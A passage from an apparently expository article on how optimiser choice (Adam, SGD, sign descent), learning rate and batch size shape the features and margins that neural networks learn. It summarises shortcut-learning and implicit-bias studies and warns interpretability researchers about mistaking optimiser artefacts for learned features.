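|---|---|---|
| First move, divided by η | (0.244, 0.075) | (1, 1) |
| Clusters where the unit is then active | Both right-hand clusters | Upper right only |
| Second move, divided by η | (0.113, 0) | (1, 1) |

Gradient descent first moves the unit mostly to the right, which makes it active on both right-hand clusters. Their vertical pulls cancel, so from then on the unit only moves horizontally. Sign descent moves the unit along the diagonal, where the lower-right cluster does not activate it, and it keeps moving diagonally. Adam takes the same first step as sign descent, and with β₁ and β₂ close to 1 the unit also ends up near the diagonal.

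In this simplified problem, the formulas of Vasudeva and colleagues imply that 59% of the units with positive output weights end up off the horizontal under sign descent or Adam, compared with 30% under gradient descent. The difference is larger when the clusters have some spread, because a unit is then active on a few points from other clusters, which tilt its gradient towards the horizontal. Under gradient descent, this tilt eventually makes every unit horizontal. It has no effect on sign descent as long as the vertical entry of the gradient keeps its sign.

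The units that sign descent produces give a point (x, y) a score proportional to

max(0, x + y) + max(0, x − y) − 2 max(0, −x)

At (−0.08, 0.3) the score is 0.06, so the network predicts +1, as the best boundary does. Gradient descent's vertical line gives −1.

Few points fall in the region where the two boundaries disagree. With 5,000 training points and the usual classification loss, Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher than SGD's, and about 0.6 points higher when the clusters were closer together. Adam's boundary was less bent with mini-batches of 50 than with full-batch training, but still more bent than SGD's.

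### When the data offers a shortcut

Much larger gaps appeared on data with a spurious correlation, where an easy feature usually predicts the label but sometimes fails. In the Waterbirds photographs, for example, the background usually matches the type of bird. Vasudeva and colleagues sorted the test examples into groups by label and shortcut, then recorded the accuracy in the worst group:

| Dataset | What the network should use | Shortcut | SGD | Adam |
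|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | The bird | Background | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | Negation words | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| CivilComments | Whether a comment is toxic | Mentions of demographic groups | 43.7% | 69.6% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Picture of a car or truck | Handwritten digit above it | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Boolean features | A rule on eight inputs | One other input | 89.6% | 97.9% |

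(The last row gives ordinary test accuracy.)

The gaps on Waterbirds and CelebA are within the error bars. Some of the other gaps may partly reflect tuning, because on the first four datasets the team fixed SGD's learning rate but tried two rates for Adam. On CivilComments, SGD was also well behind on average accuracy, at 73.0% against 83.7%, so it may simply have trained less well. The MultiNLI result is harder to explain this way because the average accuracies were close, at 80.2% and 81.8%.

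Neither optimiser did well on MNIST-CIFAR, where both networks relied heavily on the digit. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy to 71.0% for SGD and 84.7% for Adam, so both networks had evidently learned something about vehicles that their original last layers barely used. SGD started at a learning rate of 0.001 here, and Das and colleagues found that plain SGD could train a ResNet poorly at that rate.

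The Boolean task gives the fairest comparison, because the team searched over learning rates for both optimisers and compared the networks at similar training loss. They then retrained the last layer to predict either the intended rule or the shortcut, to measure how much of each the hidden layers had captured. The correlation with the intended rule was 0.87 for Adam and 0.51 for SGD. For the shortcut, it was 0.36 for Adam and 0.78 for SGD. Both networks learned the shortcut early, but Adam's later lost most of it while SGD's kept it.

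### A high learning rate can delay memorisation

Changing only the learning rate can also affect which patterns a network learns first. In *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, Li, Wei and Ma (2019) added a small patch to 40,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs. The patch revealed the photograph's class, but a simple classifier could not easily read it. Whenever one of these 40,000 came up in training, the network saw the photograph with its patch 80% of the time and the patch alone the other 20%.

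They trained an image classifier with SGD for 60 epochs. One run kept the learning rate at 0.004 throughout. The other started at 0.1 and dropped to 0.004 at epoch 30. The low-rate network learned to read the patches very quickly, while the high-rate network ignored them until the rate dropped. The table shows accuracy on clean photographs that the networks had not seen:

| Training data | Low rate throughout | High rate, then low |
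|---|---|---|
| Photographs, most with patches | 69.9% | 87.6% |
| Only 10,000 clean photographs | 65% | 76% |
| All 50,000 photographs, clean | 83% | 90% |

The network trained at the low learning rate did only slightly better with the 40,000 patched photographs than it would have done without them. Once it could classify these photographs by their patches, it made little error on them and so learned little from the rest of the picture.

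Li and colleagues attribute the delay to the noisy steps at a high learning rate, which keep disrupting the particular combination of active and inactive units needed to read the patch. They proved this for a two-layer network trained with added gradient noise. To test this explanation, they kept the rate low but added noise just before each activation function, then reduced the noise at epoch 30. Accuracy on clean photographs rose to 81.4%, closing about two-thirds of the gap.

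In the proof, noise and weight decay balance each other, much as they do in the random-walk model of AdamW. The random part of the weights therefore keeps the same spread throughout the high-learning-rate phase, even though its individual entries keep changing. The process that delays memorisation would not be visible in the RMS weight.

D'Angelo and colleagues' later experiment supports the claim that a high starting learning rate helps, but it does not test the order of learning. In the patch experiment, Li and colleagues tuned the strength of the patch because, at other strengths, both networks would ignore it or both would overfit to it. Their result therefore shows that the learning rate can change the order of learning, but not how often this happens with natural data.

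The result also does not show whether a higher learning rate would have made SGD-trained networks rely less on the shortcuts in Vasudeva and colleagues' tests. A high rate favours patterns that a simple classifier can fit. In the patch experiment those patterns were in the photographs themselves, but in the shortcut datasets the simple pattern is the misleading one.

### What the optimisers prefer if training never ends

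Other research examines the solution an optimiser approaches if training continues forever. The usual setting is a linear classifier trained on separable data, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. On such data, the weights keep growing under the usual classification loss, and their direction determines which class the classifier predicts.

The margin is the lowest score that any training example gets for its correct label, after rescaling the weights to a fixed size. The margin depends on the norm used to measure that size. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of the weight vector, and the ℓ∞ norm is the magnitude of its largest entry.

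*Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) summarises earlier results showing that gradient descent and SGD with any batch size approach the direction with the largest ℓ2 margin. Momentum does not change the direction that gradient descent approaches in linear models. Full-batch Adam approaches the direction with the largest ℓ∞ margin if the learning rate decays suitably and ε is zero. If ε is positive, it eventually dominates the denominator of Adam's update as the gradients shrink, and Adam then approaches the direction with the largest ℓ2 margin.

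For example, suppose the training data consists of (3, 1) with the label +1 and (−3, −1) with the label −1. Both features predict the label, but the first gives a stronger signal. The ℓ2 solution has weights in the ratio 3 to 1, and the ℓ∞ solution has equal weights. Both classify the training data perfectly, but they predict opposite labels for a new example (−1, 2). The ℓ2 weights give a score of 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1, while equal weights give −1 + 2 = 1.

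Here Adam relies less on the stronger feature, which is consistent with its advantage on data with shortcuts. But this result comes from a linear model, and even in linear models Adam's bias depends on the batch size.

### Single examples can remove Adam's preference

Baek and colleagues proved that Adam can approach the ℓ2 solution instead when it trains on one example at a time. Their clearest case uses data in which all the features of an example have the same magnitude, such as these four examples with the label +1:

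(1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3), (4, −4, 4, −4)

The gradient from a single example is a multiple of its features, so its square is the same for every weight. Adam's running average of these squares is then also uniform, and dividing by its square root scales every weight's update equally. Full-batch Adam averages the gradients before squaring them. Some entries partly cancel in that average, so the divisors differ between weights.

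For these four examples, the ℓ2 solution has weights in the ratio 19 : 13 : 11 : 5. In an ℓ∞ solution, the first two weights are equal and the fourth is at most one-eighth as large. In the team's experiments, Adam approached the ℓ2 direction when it used one example per step and the ℓ∞ direction when it used the full batch.

With other data, single-example Adam can approach a solution between the two, or even the ℓ∞ one. Signum, which takes the sign of the averaged gradient, stays biased towards the ℓ∞ solution at any batch size if its momentum coefficient is close enough to 1.

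### The learning-rate schedule matters too

In February 2026, Gronich and Vardi extended the ℓ∞ result to smooth homogeneous networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c. For simple networks without biases, that power is the number of layers. The proof requires the learning rate to fall quickly enough. It covers points that satisfy the conditions for a maximum margin, but these points may not have the largest margin.

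Their November paper shows how much depends on the schedule. For a network with three layers and a learning rate proportional to a power of the step number t, the results are:

| How the learning rate falls | What full-batch Adam favours in the end |
|---|---|
| Faster than t^(−0.67) | A large ℓ∞ margin |
| Between t^(−0.67) and t^(−0.17) | A large ℓ∞ margin, if the gradient settles into a direction with no zero entries |
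| Slower than t^(−0.17), or not at all | A large ℓ2 margin that counts some weights more than others, depending on the run |

In the last row, the relative sizes of Adam's divisors settle because v̂ can fall to no less than about β₂ times its previous value at each step. When the gradients shrink faster than this allows, old gradients dominate v̂. The steps then shrink, which limits how fast the loss can fall. The loss eventually halves about every 1,390 steps with β₂ = 0.999 and about every 27 with β₂ = 0.95, almost regardless of the learning-rate schedule.

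Gronich and Vardi proved that, in this regime, no single measure of size describes which solutions Adam tends to reach, even in a linear network with one unit per layer.

### Why the final limit says little about early training

These theorems require a network to classify every training example correctly. A network early in training does not yet do so, and language models usually stop training long before they fit all their text.

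Gradient descent also approaches the limit very slowly. An example with a high score s contributes a gradient roughly proportional to e^(−s), so the score grows like the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from a thousand steps to a million only doubles that logarithm. The starting weights can therefore affect the direction of the weights for a very long time.

Weight decay makes the limit even less relevant. According to earlier work on AdamW, its final solution has the lowest loss under a cap on the largest weight. The cap is 1/λ, the weight size at which Adam's largest usual step, η, equals the decay, ηλ|w|. With λ = 0.1, the cap is 10, far above the RMS weight of about 0.07 that the random-walk model predicts for η = 0.001.

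In the cluster example, the outcome for many units depends on the first two steps. Vasudeva and colleagues point out that, in a separable version of the problem, both the straight and the bent boundary meet the conditions for a maximum margin under either norm. The late-time theory therefore cannot explain why the two optimisers led to different boundaries.

### Is the difference only tuning and batch size?

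Many comparisons between Adam and SGD use a batch size that suits Adam. *Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025) tuned the learning rate and momentum of both on language models with 160 million parameters. After training on 1.3 billion tokens, SGD with momentum was close to Adam at a batch size of 64 passages but far behind at 1,024. In longer runs with batches of 8 or 16, SGD did slightly better than Adam on models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

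A calculation for sign descent shows why Adam might benefit more than SGD from large batches. Suppose the noise in a single example's gradient is 100 times as large as the true gradient. Each sign step moves the weight by η, but often in the wrong direction. With 64 examples per batch, the correct and incorrect steps mostly cancel, and the average movement in the right direction is 0.06η per step. With 1,024 examples, it is 0.25η. SGD's average movement per step is the same for both batch sizes because the noise averages to zero. Larger batches mean fewer steps for the same amount of text, so SGD makes less progress.

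*Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shift in language, image, genomics and graph tasks, with the advantage moving from SGD to Adam as the batch size grew. The crossover point depended on the data and the architecture, and came at much larger batches for images. A vision transformer could train better with SGD, while a language model that used convolutions instead of attention still trained better with Adam. At batch sizes close to 1, tuning Adam's β₁ and β₂ separately reduced SGD's lead.

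The batch size can affect what the network learns as well as how fast. At a batch size of 1,024, Srećković and colleagues found that SGD lagged behind Adam most on rare words and word fragments. That pattern disappeared at a batch size of 64. A network trained with SGD may therefore seem to lack some knowledge only because it has made less progress.

But both studies mainly measured loss, and networks with similar losses can still rely on different features. The Boolean experiment found a clear difference at similar training loss, and Kaul and colleagues' SGD model matched the Adam model's perplexity with almost no outlier channels. Tuning and batch size are good reasons to doubt the size of the gap on CivilComments or MNIST-CIFAR, but they do not show that the optimiser doesn't affect what a network learns.

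The size of this effect might also depend on the batch size. The linear theory of Baek and colleagues and the cluster experiment suggest that smaller batches make Adam behave more like gradient descent. Repeating the shortcut tests at several batch sizes, with both optimisers tuned each time, would show whether this is also true in larger networks.

### From a weight statistic to a learned feature

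Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers should design optimisers for the kind of solution they produce as well as for speed. They trained a small network on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, one after another. Shampoo preserved what the network had learned from the earlier versions better than SGD or AdamW. It also produced hidden activations that varied along fewer directions, even when the optimisers started from the same weights.

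Pascanu and colleagues also propose an optimiser that would change the weights' distribution on purpose. It multiplies each weight's gradient by the weight's magnitude raised to some power. With a power of 1, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as far as a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Small weights therefore tend to stay near zero, so one could remove many of them with little harm. The evidence comes from an earlier method that achieves a similar effect by rewriting the weights. They describe their own examples as closer to thought experiments.

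None of these experiments shows that an early weight statistic causes a network to learn a particular feature. To show that, researchers would have to change the statistic during training, keep everything else the same and measure the feature afterwards. Frankle and colleagues changed the weights directly, but they measured accuracy rather than a particular feature. Li and colleagues did measure how much the network relied on the patch, but they added noise to the activations instead of changing the weights.

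The nearest result comes from the Boolean task, where Vasudeva and colleagues varied the scale of the random starting weights:

| Starting scale, relative to a common default | Intended rule, SGD | Intended rule, Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.87 |

(The numbers are correlations with the rule after retraining the last layer.)

The starting scale of the weights strongly affected how well the hidden layers captured the intended rule with SGD, but made almost no difference with Adam. This fits Das and colleagues' finding that Adam largely overwrites the starting scale. So the size of the weights can influence which features a network learns. But the researchers chose this scale before training, so the result does not show that Adam learns the rule better because of how it changes the weights' size.

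A more direct test would train the same network with SGD and Adam from identical starting weights. At step 1,000, researchers could rescale each layer of the SGD network to match the RMS weight of the Adam network, then continue training with SGD. If the rescaled network relied less on the shortcut than an unaltered SGD network at the same training loss, the RMS weight would be part of the cause. Replacing the singular values while keeping the singular directions would similarly test the effect of the spectrum.

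Until such tests exist, people who interpret networks from their weights risk mistaking effects of the optimiser for learned features. In the simplified cluster problem, the direction from the origin to the upper-right cluster is 53 degrees above the horizontal. Some units trained with gradient descent point exactly that way, whereas units trained with sign descent point at 45 degrees because each update changes both weights by the same amount. Someone reading the weights might conclude that the network had found a diagonal pattern in the data, when the 45-degree angle actually comes from the update rule.

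Outlier channels and heavy-tailed spectra can also be mistaken for learned features, since the choice of optimiser or learning rate can produce them without making the network more accurate. One check is to retrain the network with a different optimiser and see whether the supposed feature appears in a similar form. Another is to remove it from the trained network and see whether the predictions change on the examples where it should matter.
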